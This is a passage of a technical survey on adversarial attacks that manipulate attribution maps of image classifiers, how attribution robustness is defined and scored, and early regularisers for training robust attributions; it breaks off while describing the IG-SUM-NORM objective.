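# Training models for robust attributions, and the risk of overfitting the attacks used to test them

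## Attributions and the attacks used to test them

Attribution methods score how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and software usually displays their scores as a heat map over the image. People use these maps to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, such as the shadow on a lung rather than a mark in the corner of the X-ray.

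Small, deliberate changes to an input can rearrange an attribution map without changing the prediction. An *explanation attack* is a deliberate change to an input or a model meant to control the attribution, whatever happens to the prediction. Many researchers have responded by training models whose maps change little under attack. They usually add a *regulariser*, a term in the training loss that favours models with a wanted property, in this case stable attributions. They then test the trained model by attacking it, often with the same kind of attack used in training. A good result may mean that the maps are robust in general, or that the model has overfitted the attack and resists that one procedure but little else.

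### Classifiers, gradients and attribution maps

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, a list of *d* numbers called features, and returns one score for each class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 features. The predicted class, *F(x)*, is the class with the highest score. The *input gradient* of a class score is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to the features. Entry *i* is the rate at which the score changes when feature *i* changes slightly and the other features stay fixed.

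An *attribution*, or attribution map, written *h(x)*, gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the features. Of the many ways to assign these scores, five matter most for what follows.

The plain gradient method uses the input gradient as the attribution map, often without the signs. It takes little compute but measures only local sensitivity. If a class score has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even for a feature the prediction depends on.

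Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gets round this by looking at more than one point. The user picks a baseline *x′* that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and the method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

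Integrated Gradients scores add up to *f(x) − f(x′)*, the change in output between baseline and input. This property is called completeness. For the toy model *f = x₁x₂*, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the plain gradient is (3, 2). Integrated Gradients gives (3, 3), which adds up to the output of 6.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, image models built from layers of small pattern detectors called channels. At the last such layer, each channel *k* produces a coarse grid of activations *a_k* that marks where in the picture its pattern turned up. The method weights each grid by *w_k*, the average gradient of the class score over the grid's cells, adds the weighted grids and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

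$$h(x) = \mathrm{upscale}\Big(\sum_k w_k a_k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues presented it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) as a generalisation of an older technique that worked only for certain architectures.

LIME and SHAP work by querying the model many times and don't need its gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain a single prediction, LIME makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. This model's coefficients are the attribution.

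*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP treats features as players in a team and credits each one with its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Calculating these values exactly is NP-hard (*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, 2022), so the common version, Kernel SHAP, estimates them with a LIME-style regression. SHAP scores also obey a sum rule, which the original LIME scores need not.

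These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. So there is no agreed correct map to compare an attacked map with. In most attacks, the attacker instead tries to make the map differ from the one the same method produced before the attack, or resemble a map the attacker has chosen.

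### The attack as an optimisation problem

The usual formal statement comes from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit them with the first attack of this kind. The attacker looks for a perturbation *δ*, to add to the input, that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\quad F(x+\delta) = F(x)$$

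*D* measures how much the map has changed. The first constraint caps the change in each feature at *ε*, the *perturbation budget*. On the usual 0 to 255 scale for colour values, a budget of 8 lets each value change by up to about 3% of its range, which a viewer will hardly notice. The second constraint keeps the predicted class the same.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so attackers search for an approximate solution. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

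1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to the input. For each colour value, this tells the attacker whether to raise or lower it.
3. Move every colour value by one small, fixed step in the helpful direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than *ε* from its starting point. This is the projection.
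5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

There are two common ways to handle the constraint on the class. Ghorbani and colleagues ran the search without it, then kept the image whose map had changed most among all those from the search that still had the original label. Others use a weighted sum of a prediction term and an attribution term as the objective, so they must choose the weight.

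Many attribution maps are gradients, so the attacker needs a second derivative in step 2. In networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero, that derivative is zero. Attackers therefore use a smooth substitute for the ReLU while they search.

### What the first attacks showed

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of *D*. The top-*k* attack lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest at the start. The mass-centre attack shifts the map's centre of gravity as far as possible, and the targeted attack concentrates the scores in a region the attacker picks. They ran 300 rounds of search on each of 512 ImageNet photographs that a pre-trained network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. They attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer.

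A control experiment shifted each pixel up or down at random by the full budget. At a budget of 8, this random noise alone left an average of fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. The top-*k* and mass-centre attacks changed the maps far more without changing the predicted labels. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the targeted attack moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck.

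The figure for random noise overstates its effect, because counting the top 1,000 pixels exaggerates local changes. Noise reshuffled the scores locally but left the overall shape of the maps much the same, whereas the mass-centre attack visibly changed which part of the image the maps highlighted.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient map is correct both before and after the attack, because it gives the network's local sensitivity at each image, and that sensitivity differs between the two. To a first approximation, the gradient changes by *Hδ*, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score and *δ* is the perturbation. A linear model has *H* = 0, so perturbing the input cannot change its gradient map. A deep network's class score curves sharply, and many small changes add up across thousands of input dimensions. On this account the fault lies in the model, which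 is a reason to change the training as well as the method for computing the map.

They also compared, for 1,000 small images, the direction in input space that most disturbs the map with the direction that most disturbs the prediction. The two can be at right angles. The angle between two directions at a single point is only weak evidence that training a model to protect its predictions would do little to protect its maps.

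The attacks of 2017 mostly scrambled a map or dragged it towards some region. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can dictate the whole map. Given a target map *hᵗ*, they searched for an image *x̃* that makes this loss small:

$$\|h(\tilde{x}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the map towards the target. The second keeps the whole output vector close to its original value, which is stricter than preserving only the top class, and *γ* sets their relative weight. In their best-known example, the target is a picture of a sentence, so the heat map of an ordinary-looking photograph shows the words "this explanation was manipulated". In another, a photograph of a dog produces the heat map of a photograph of a cat.

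The attack was tested on 100 random ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, using a VGG-16 network. The methods included plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, but not Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP. The network's predicted class stayed the same for every image, and the median change in the output vector was around one thousandth. Results were comparable for three other network architectures and for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

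Both groups attacked undefended networks and had full access to the weights. Their results show that a simple search finds harmful perturbations for common attribution methods on common models. They do not show how often an attacker without that access would succeed.

### Three goals for an attacker

Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* sorts explanation attacks first by what the attacker can change. An attack on the input alters one image and leaves the model unchanged. An attack on the model alters the network so that it stays accurate but produces misleading attribution maps. For example, *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes models whose training pushes the highlighted area out to the image borders. Most robust training methods address attacks on the input.

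They then sort attacks by goal. The attacker can preserve or alter the prediction, and can preserve or alter the attribution. Preserving both would not be an attack, which leaves three goals. *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of one. A model correctly classifies the chest X-ray of a patient with COVID-19, and a map highlights the relevant areas. A perturbation invisible to the eye then distorts the map without changing the diagnosis. The other two rows of the table extend this example to the remaining goals.

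| Goal | Prediction | Attribution | The X-ray after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | stays | changes | Diagnosis still COVID-19; the map now points to irrelevant areas |
| Dual | changes | changes | Diagnosis now "healthy"; the map points to irrelevant areas |
| Explanation-preserving | changes | stays | Diagnosis now "healthy"; the map still highlights the original areas |

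The table omits ordinary adversarial examples, which are designed to change the prediction without regard to the attribution map. Researchers studied these for years before anyone attacked explanations.

An attack that alters the map can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any large change to the map, while a targeted attack must bring the map close to one particular picture, such as the sentence that Dombrowski and colleagues wrote into their heat map.

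Attacks with different goals need different defences. In a prediction-preserving attack, the doctor gets the right diagnosis but a misleading map of the reasons for it. In a dual attack, both the diagnosis and the map are wrong, so the doctor also looks in the wrong place. An explanation-preserving attack changes the diagnosis but leaves the map looking the same, so a doctor who treats a sensible map as a sign of a sound diagnosis will accept the wrong answer. Training that only keeps maps steady doesn't help against this attack, because the attacker also wants the map to stay the same.

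Nor is the case hypothetical. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports attacks on three time-series datasets that steered the prediction to a chosen class while holding the map close to the original, and concludes that stability alone is not a reliable sign of a trustworthy decision. (The "dual-target" of its title means that the attack controls both outputs. By the definitions in the table, these attacks are explanation-preserving.)

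### What a testbed fixes

Researchers measure the robustness of a model's attributions on a *testbed*, a fixed combination of data, model, attribution method, attack and score. Each part involves smaller choices. For example, when applying Integrated Gradients to ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues used an average image as the baseline and approximated the integral with 100 points, while Dombrowski and colleagues used a baseline of zero and 30 points.

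A testbed in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how long the full list is. This is one of several attack scenarios in the study.

| Part | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images |
| Model | ResNet20, a small convolutional network; three separately trained copies, each at least 91.57% accurate before any defence |
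| Attribution method | Grad-CAM |
| Attack: goal | Dual: any wrong class, together with a map that shows a square |
| Attack: budget | 8/255 for each colour value |
| Attack: search | PGD with 500 rounds; step size and weighting of the two terms tuned afresh for each model |
| Score | Mean squared error between the attacked map and the square; an error below 0.084 counts as a successful forgery |

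To set the threshold of 0.084, seven annotators judged whether sample maps were close to the target square, and the researchers chose the cut-off that best reproduced the majority verdict. Repeating the exercise with other targets gave thresholds of 0.141 for a map with its right half lit up and 0.132 for one with its left half lit up. The annotators also agreed less often about the left half than about the square. The fooling rate, which is the share of attacks that count as successful, therefore depends on the attacker's target map.

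As the researchers ran the search for more rounds, the attack's effect on predictions levelled off early, but the forged maps kept getting closer to the square until about 200 rounds. Researchers who stopped when accuracy levelled off would have underestimated how well an attacker can control the map.

The largest effect came from how the attack produces a wrong class. One method is to push the image away from its correct class, but this term of the objective keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, until it outweighs the term for the map. Hahnemann and colleagues also tried pushing the image towards whichever wrong class the model already rated most likely. On the same undefended models, with the same budget, the first method forged the square in 22.6% of cases and the second in 99.3%. A reader who saw only the first result would have thought that undefended models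 resisted more than three-quarters of the attacks.

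## How attribution robustness is defined and scored

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the nearby image of the same class whose map differed most from the original. This suggests calling an attribution robust at an input if no nearby input of the same class has a very different map. Researchers have defined "nearby", "same class" and "very different" in different ways.

### Twelve definitions

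Noppel and Wressnegger bring these choices into one system. Each definition combines a requirement on two maps with a condition on the two inputs, which decides whether the requirement applies to them. There are three requirements:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Equal maps:}\quad & h(x) = h(\tilde{x})\\
\text{Similar maps:}\quad & D\big(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\big) \le \eta\\
\text{Lipschitz maps:}\quad & D\big(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\big) \le K\,\|x-\tilde{x}\|
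\end{aligned}$$

*D* is again a distance between maps, and the researcher chooses the bound *η* or the constant *K* in advance. The formulas apply to maps on a common scale, so doubling every score in a map does not count as a change.

The condition can admit all pairs of inputs, only nearby pairs (at most *ε* apart), only pairs with the same predicted class, or only nearby pairs with the same predicted class. Requiring the same class makes sense because a map explains a particular prediction. If the prediction switches from "cat" to "dog", the new map explains why the model predicted "dog", so it may well look different.

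| Pairs of inputs | Equal maps | Similar maps | Lipschitz maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Useless: one map for everything | Useless: all maps nearly alike | Strict, but possible |
| Nearby | Same as for all pairs | Useful; covers changes of class | Same as for all pairs |
| Same class | Useless: one map per class | Maps within a class nearly alike | Strict, but possible |
| Nearby and same class | One map per connected region of a class | What most prediction-preserving attacks test | Stricter than similarity if *Kε* ≤ *η* |

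Adding a condition weakens a definition, because the requirement then covers fewer pairs of inputs. Equality implies both similarity and Lipschitz continuity for any *η* and *K*. For inputs at most *ε* apart, Lipschitz continuity implies similarity whenever *η* is at least *Kε*. For example, if *K* is 2, inputs at most 0.1 apart have maps at most 0.2 apart.

A similarity bound does not imply a Lipschitz bound. A similarity bound of 0.2 allows the maps for two almost identical inputs to differ by 0.2, whereas a Lipschitz bound forces the difference between the maps to shrink along with the difference between the inputs. This matters for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Their plain gradient is constant within each linear region and can jump at the border between regions. Where it jumps, no value of *K* is large enough to satisfy the Lipschitz bound.

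Noppel and Wressnegger dismiss the three definitions marked useless because an attribution that satisfies them gives almost no information about individual inputs. A method that returned the same map for every image would satisfy all twelve definitions, so none of them tests whether a map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the output depends on.

Requiring equality only between nearby inputs is equivalent to requiring it everywhere, because any image can turn into any other through a series of tiny steps, and the map must stay the same at each step. A similar argument works for Lipschitz continuity, because the changes permitted along a straight line between two images add up to *K* times the whole distance. The argument fails for similarity, because a hundred steps that each change the map by *η* can change it by 100*η* in total. It also fails under the same-class condition, because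 a class may occupy separate regions of the input space, and a path between them would pass through another class.

These equivalences hold only if the definition applies at every input. Most tests compare one input *x* with its neighbours, where attributions can even be equal, because the plain gradient of a ReLU network is constant in a small enough ball around almost any input. Some certified bounds use this fact. But robustness around each test image does not imply robustness in general. Noppel and Wressnegger sketch a two-class problem in which different inputs need different radii, and no single positive radius suits them all.

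Papers use the same terms for different properties. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, Wang and colleagues use "attributional robustness" for Lipschitz maps, while Ivankay and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues use it for similar maps among nearby inputs of the same class. "Stability" is also ambiguous. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an attribution that selects a set of features is stable if adding a few more features to the set rarely changes the prediction. An attribution could meet this definition even if a small perturbation of the input produced a quite different map.

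### Definitions that help another attacker

A defender who expects prediction-preserving attacks can use a definition with the same-class condition, which requires similar maps only for nearby inputs with the same predicted class. A dual attacker also changes the class, so this definition places no limit on the map. To cover that attacker, the definition has to require similar maps for all nearby inputs.

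The broader definition, which has no same-class condition, helps an explanation-preserving attacker by guaranteeing that the map will hardly change. Such an attacker wants to flip the diagnosis on an X-ray while keeping the map the same. Noppel and Wressnegger write that any of their definitions supports this attacker. Strictly, this follows only for definitions without the same-class condition, since the others don't restrict how the maps of two inputs with different classes may differ. In practice, though, training that makes maps more stable within a class may also make them more stable across the class boundary.

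The defender could instead require the map to change by at least some minimum whenever the class changes, so that a flipped diagnosis is visible in the map. But this would help an untargeted dual attacker, who wants to change both the class and the map, because changing the class would then also change the map. Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how far the requirements for different attackers conflict, but a claim that a model's attributions are robust is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker.

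### Random noise and robust predictions

All twelve definitions concern the worst permitted input. Many evaluations measure something milder, the response of the map to random noise. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) gives a common formula, an estimate of the Lipschitz constant around one input:

$$L(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in N(x)} \frac{\|h(x) - h(\tilde{x})\|_2}{\|x - \tilde{x}\|_2}$$

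*N(x)* is the set of inputs within a fixed distance of *x*. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed taking the maximum over this neighbourhood in 2018, and Bhatt and colleagues later replaced it with an average. An average can look excellent even if a few neighbours have completely different maps, and those are the inputs attackers look for.

Even the measured maximum depends on how well the search finds it. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which evaluates maps of a model's uncertainty, approximates a maximum of this kind from 50 perturbed copies of each input. If the copies are random, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose one score in a map responds equally strongly to each of the 3,072 colour values of a small image. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can make all 3,072 effects add up. Under random noise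 of the same size, most effects cancel, and the typical shift is only √3,072 times the effect of a single value. The attacker's shift is therefore √3,072, or about 55, times the typical random shift, while the largest of 50 random shifts would usually be two or three times the typical one.

Hahnemann and colleagues distinguish stability, the principle that similar inputs should yield similar attribution maps, from robustness against worst-case manipulation. Large changes under random noise show that a map is not robust, but a map that barely changes under such noise may still be easy to attack.

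Attribution robustness is also separate from prediction robustness, and a model can have either without the other. No perturbation can alter the gradient map of a linear classifier, but a small one may still change its prediction. Suppose the difference between two class scores depends on 3,072 colour values, each with a weight of size 0.01. Changing every colour value by 8/255 can then shift that difference by about 0.96, which is enough to change the prediction if the leading class is ahead by less than that.

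A stable prediction can also have an unstable gradient map. Suppose one class scores 10 points above its rivals on every input, and we add 0.01 sin(1000*x₁*) to its score. The added term can never change the prediction, but its slope swings between −10 and 10 whenever *x₁* changes by about 0.003, which makes the gradient map highly unstable.

### Scores for comparing two maps

To apply any of these definitions except equality, researchers need a measure of how far apart two maps are. The simplest looks only at the highest-scoring pixels. If *S* is the set of the top *k* pixels before the attack and *T* the set afterwards, the top-*k* overlap is

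$$\frac{|S \cap T|}{k}$$

The score ignores the order of the pixels within each set and all pixels outside the two sets. Some authors instead divide the number of shared pixels by the number in the union of the two sets, as *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) does when comparing the maps of compressed and uncompressed models. Two sets that share half their pixels then score one third instead of one half.

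Rank correlations compare how two attribution maps order all the pixels. Spearman's *ρ* replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's *τ* takes the number of pixel pairs that the two maps put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both range from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. They give unimportant pixels great influence. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the 100 most important ones take part in only 0.4% of all pairs.

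Cosine similarity and mean squared error use the scores themselves. Cosine similarity treats each map as a long vector and measures the angle between the two, so overall brightness does not matter. Mean squared error averages the squared difference at each pixel, and brightness does matter:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2$$

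The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. For two maps *a* and *b*, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

where *μ* stands for a mean, *σ²* for a variance and *σ_ab* for the covariance. The constants *C₁* and *C₂* prevent division by values near zero. The formula rewards maps with similar brightness, similar contrast and a similar pattern. Software usually computes it in small windows and averages the results.

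These scores can differ widely for the same change. For example, a map of 224 by 224 pixels might be zero everywhere except for a vertical line, one pixel wide and 100 pixels tall, where every value is 1. In one attack, the line moves one column to the right, less than half a percent of the image's width, and the map looks the same to a viewer. In another attack, the line moves to the far side of the image.

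| Score | Perfect match | Line moves one column | Line moves to the far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-100 overlap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman and Kendall, corrected for ties | 1 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| SSIM over the whole map (*C₁* = 0.0001, *C₂* = 0.0009) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Each score gives the harmless shift and the harmful one the same value, because it compares pixels position by position, regardless of how far the line has moved. Top-100 overlap counts both shifts as total failures, so it understates the robustness of the map that barely moved. Mean squared error is close to perfect in both cases, since nearly all the pixels are zero before and after, so it overstates the robustness of the map whose line crossed the image. Real maps are less extreme than a line one pixel wide, but gradient maps are often grainy,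 with high-scoring and low-scoring pixels side by side.

Researchers then have to combine the results for many images. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that most researchers average them, and that the lowest similarity can be more informative about robustness. The online catalogue of DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists success rates, such as the fooling rate, as another option. If an attack reduces the similarity to 0 for 10 maps out of 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average similarity is 0.9, the lowest is 0 and the success rate is 10%.

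### The case against pixel-by-pixel scores

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that the usual scores have made attributions look more fragile than they are. Their alternatives, which they call LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), count a pixel as matched if it lies close enough to its counterpart. Let *N_w(S)* be all the pixels within *w* rows and *w* columns of some pixel in *S*. Then

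$$\text{LENS-precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS-recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

With *w* = 0, both equal the ordinary overlap. With *w* = 1, the line that moved one column scores a perfect 1 and the line that crossed the image scores 0, which is how a viewer would judge them. Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's score with the average over its window.

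They also propose choosing the top pixels differently, because an ordinary top-*k* set often clusters in one part of an image that has several important parts. Their procedure picks the highest-scoring pixel, rules out its neighbours, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has *k* "diverse" pixels.

The experiments used five image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), traffic signs, flowers and ImageNet. Kamath and colleagues ran the top-*k* and mass-centre attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, and random noise of the same size. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for digits and 0.1 for clothing on a 0 to 1 scale, and 8 for signs and flowers on a 0 to 255 scale. The results below are for Integrated Gradients on ordinarily trained models.

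| Images | Perturbation | Top-*k* overlap | LENS-precision | LENS-precision, diverse pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (*k* = 100, *w* = 1) | Top-*k* attack | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| | Random noise | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Flowers (*k* = 1,000, *w* = 2) | Top-*k* attack | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| | Random noise | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet (*k* = 1,000, *w* = 3) | Top-*k* attack | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
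| | Random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The ImageNet results support part of the argument by showing that noise reshuffles the top pixels locally. Only 31% of the original top pixels stay in the top set, but 85% have a new top pixel within three rows and columns. On Fashion-MNIST, noise lowered the overlap slightly more than the mass-centre attack did (to 0.54, compared with 0.56).

But Kamath and colleagues go further and blame the fragility of attributions on fragile scores, and the same table is evidence against this. Under the top-*k* attack on ImageNet, LENS-precision is only 0.32. Most of the original top pixels therefore have no new top pixel nearby, so small shifts can't explain the result.

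The new scores can also be too high. A LENS score can never be lower than the ordinary overlap, so a higher score proves nothing by itself. The windows can cover much of the image, too. On Fashion-MNIST, 100 windows of 9 pixels each could cover all 784 pixels, and two unrelated maps would then match perfectly. Diverse pixels make this worse by spreading the windows out. On the flowers, the score for diverse pixels is 0.96 after an attack and 0.98 after random noise, even though the attack cut the ordinary overlap to 0.18. A fair test would include the score for two unrelated maps for comparison.

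Kamath and colleagues checked their scores against human judgement in a survey. Participants saw an image of a flower and two attribution maps, one of them from a perturbed copy of the image, without knowing which was which. In one question about an attacked image, the top-1,000 overlap was 0.34 and the LENS-precision was 0.93, and 70% of the answers counted as agreeing with LENS. In another, the overlap was 0.08 and the LENS-precision was 0.52, and 81% of the answers agreed with LENS. When the perturbation was random noise, 94% agreed.

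However, the survey's scoring favours LENS. It counted an answer as support for LENS if the participant found the maps similar, said that both explained the image well but were dissimilar, or preferred the map from the perturbed copy and called the other one different. In the last two cases, participants did notice a change, as the low overlap suggests. The survey shows that many viewers still accept an attacked map as an explanation, but not that they see no difference.

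A high LENS score may also reflect the choice of attack. The top-*k* attack is designed to reduce ordinary overlap. When Kamath and colleagues modified it to target LENS-precision, the attack was less effective by both scores, and they concluded that attacking the new scores may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds a strong attack on LENS scores, good LENS results come from tests that use attacks designed to lower other scores.

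The choice of score can reverse a comparison between models. Kamath and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet50 with one that had undergone adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered at each step to change its predictions. Under random noise on ImageNet, the adversarially trained model had lower overlap for Integrated Gradients (0.19 against 0.26) but higher LENS-precision (0.80 against 0.71). They conclude that adversarial training clearly benefits attributions on smaller datasets but not on larger ones. Their ImageNet evidence comes only from random noise, and by the overlap score the conclusion holds for four of the six attribution methods they tried. For the other two, adversarial training raised overlap, from 0.29 to 0.56 for DeepLIFT and from 0.10 to 0.24 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

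### Which inputs count as similar

The result of a robustness test also depends on which inputs count as similar. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that researchers usually pick inputs that are close in pixel values or look alike to a person, although the model may treat them as quite different. If the model's output changes a lot, a faithful attribution map should change too, so the test penalizes the attribution method for a weakness of the model. In one of their examples, adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 per value to copies of an image made the model misclassify about half of them, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%.

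A same-class condition would remove those copies, but Kiourti and colleagues want more than that. They count an input as similar only if the score of the originally predicted class *y* also stays within a bound *b*, and they measure the average change in the map over such inputs:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\,\|h(x)-h(\tilde{x})\|_2 \quad\text{where}\quad |f_y(x)-f_y(\tilde{x})| \le b,\;\; \|x-\tilde{x}\|_2 \le r$$

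OSR stands for "output similarity-based robustness", and lower values are better. The method finds similar inputs by training a small generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It trains a new pair for each test image, on about 1,500 copies of that image, with extra loss terms that control the class and its score. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

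They then trained an accurate and an inaccurate model on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An older measure, the largest change in the map among nearby training images of the same class, ranked the attribution methods differently for the two models. Integrated Gradients came last on the accurate CIFAR-10 model and fourth on the inaccurate one. On every dataset, OSR ranked the methods the same way for both models.

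A ranking that stays the same can still be wrong, and a method's robustness might depend on the model it explains. The images also fit the definition only loosely, because Kiourti and colleagues set no explicit limit on distance when generating them and chose a large bound on the class score, 5 points in the examples they show. The objection is weaker against some earlier work, since Dombrowski and colleagues already kept the whole output vector close to its original value.

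OSR is an average, so it can miss the rare input that an attacker would find. It is also meant to compare attribution methods regardless of the model's quality, whereas robust training changes the model and keeps the method. Still, Kiourti and colleagues conclude that researchers first built their robustness tests from adversarial attacks and then designed training regularisers to do well on those tests. The paper's experiments did not include models trained with such regularisers, so they do not show whether the resulting robustness extends beyond the tests.

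## Regularisers that train on attacked attributions

Ordinary adversarial training updates a model on images altered to change its predictions. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers adapted this idea to attribution maps in five methods that later papers used as baselines. Most of them attack the map, or something closely related to it, during training and update the model so that the attack has less effect. Their original results are now out of date because later researchers retested several of the methods with stronger attacks.

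### The nested objective

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, wrote down a general form that covers most of these methods:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(h(\tilde{x}),h(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *θ* denotes the model's weights, *ℓ* the classification loss on an image *x* with label *y*, and *λ* the strength of the regulariser. The inner problem is an explanation attack, and the outer problem is training the weights to make both the loss and the worst change in the map small.

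In a second version, the maximum covers the classification loss as well:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\,\ell(\tilde{x},y;\theta)+\lambda\, D\big(h(\tilde{x}),h(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first version trains the model to classify clean images, so it does not directly protect predictions. The second trains it to classify attacked images, so it protects predictions as well as attributions. With *λ* = 0, the second version is ordinary adversarial training.

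Each training step alternates between the two problems. The numbers below are the settings that *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used for handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1.

1. Take a batch of 50 images and move each to a random point within the budget of 0.3 per pixel.
2. Keep the weights fixed and compute the regulariser at the perturbed image. This requires Integrated Gradients, which the trainer approximates with gradients at 10 points along a line.
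3. Take one PGD step of 0.01 per pixel to increase the regulariser.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 40 rounds.
5. Keep the perturbed image fixed and compute the whole training loss, this time with 50 points along the line.
6. Differentiate the loss with respect to the weights, update them, and go on to the next batch with a fresh attack.

The attack takes most of the training time. For each weight update, forty rounds with 10 points each require 400 gradients per image, which the trainer then has to differentiate again. Chen and colleagues therefore used fewer points in the attack than in the update.

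The search in steps 2 to 4 finds only a lower bound on the true maximum. If it misses the worst perturbation, the update reduces the attribution change at a milder one, and the training loss can make the model look more robust than it is.

### Penalising the attribution of a change in loss

Chen and colleagues protect Integrated Gradients, but they use it in an unusual way. They replace the black baseline with the original image, and the class score with the loss. The resulting attribution, written IG(*x*, *x′*), divides the change in loss between the original image *x* and the perturbed image *x′* among the pixels. Their first objective, IG-NORM, penalises the sum of its absolute values:

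$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'}\big\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big\|_1$$

By completeness, the entries of IG(*x*, *x′*) add up to *ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)*. If the penalty were the plain sum of the entries, with *λ* = 1, the objective would be *ℓ(x)* plus the largest possible rise in loss. This total equals the loss at the worst perturbed image, which is what ordinary adversarial training minimises. Chen and colleagues regard adversarial training as a weak form of attribution training because large positive and negative entries can cancel out in a sum unless their absolute values are taken first.

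Another special case approximates the integral with a single gradient taken at the original image. The penalty then reduces to the size of the loss's input gradient, a regulariser from 1992.

Their second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, combines the two penalties. It adds the absolute values, with a weight *β*, to ordinary adversarial training:

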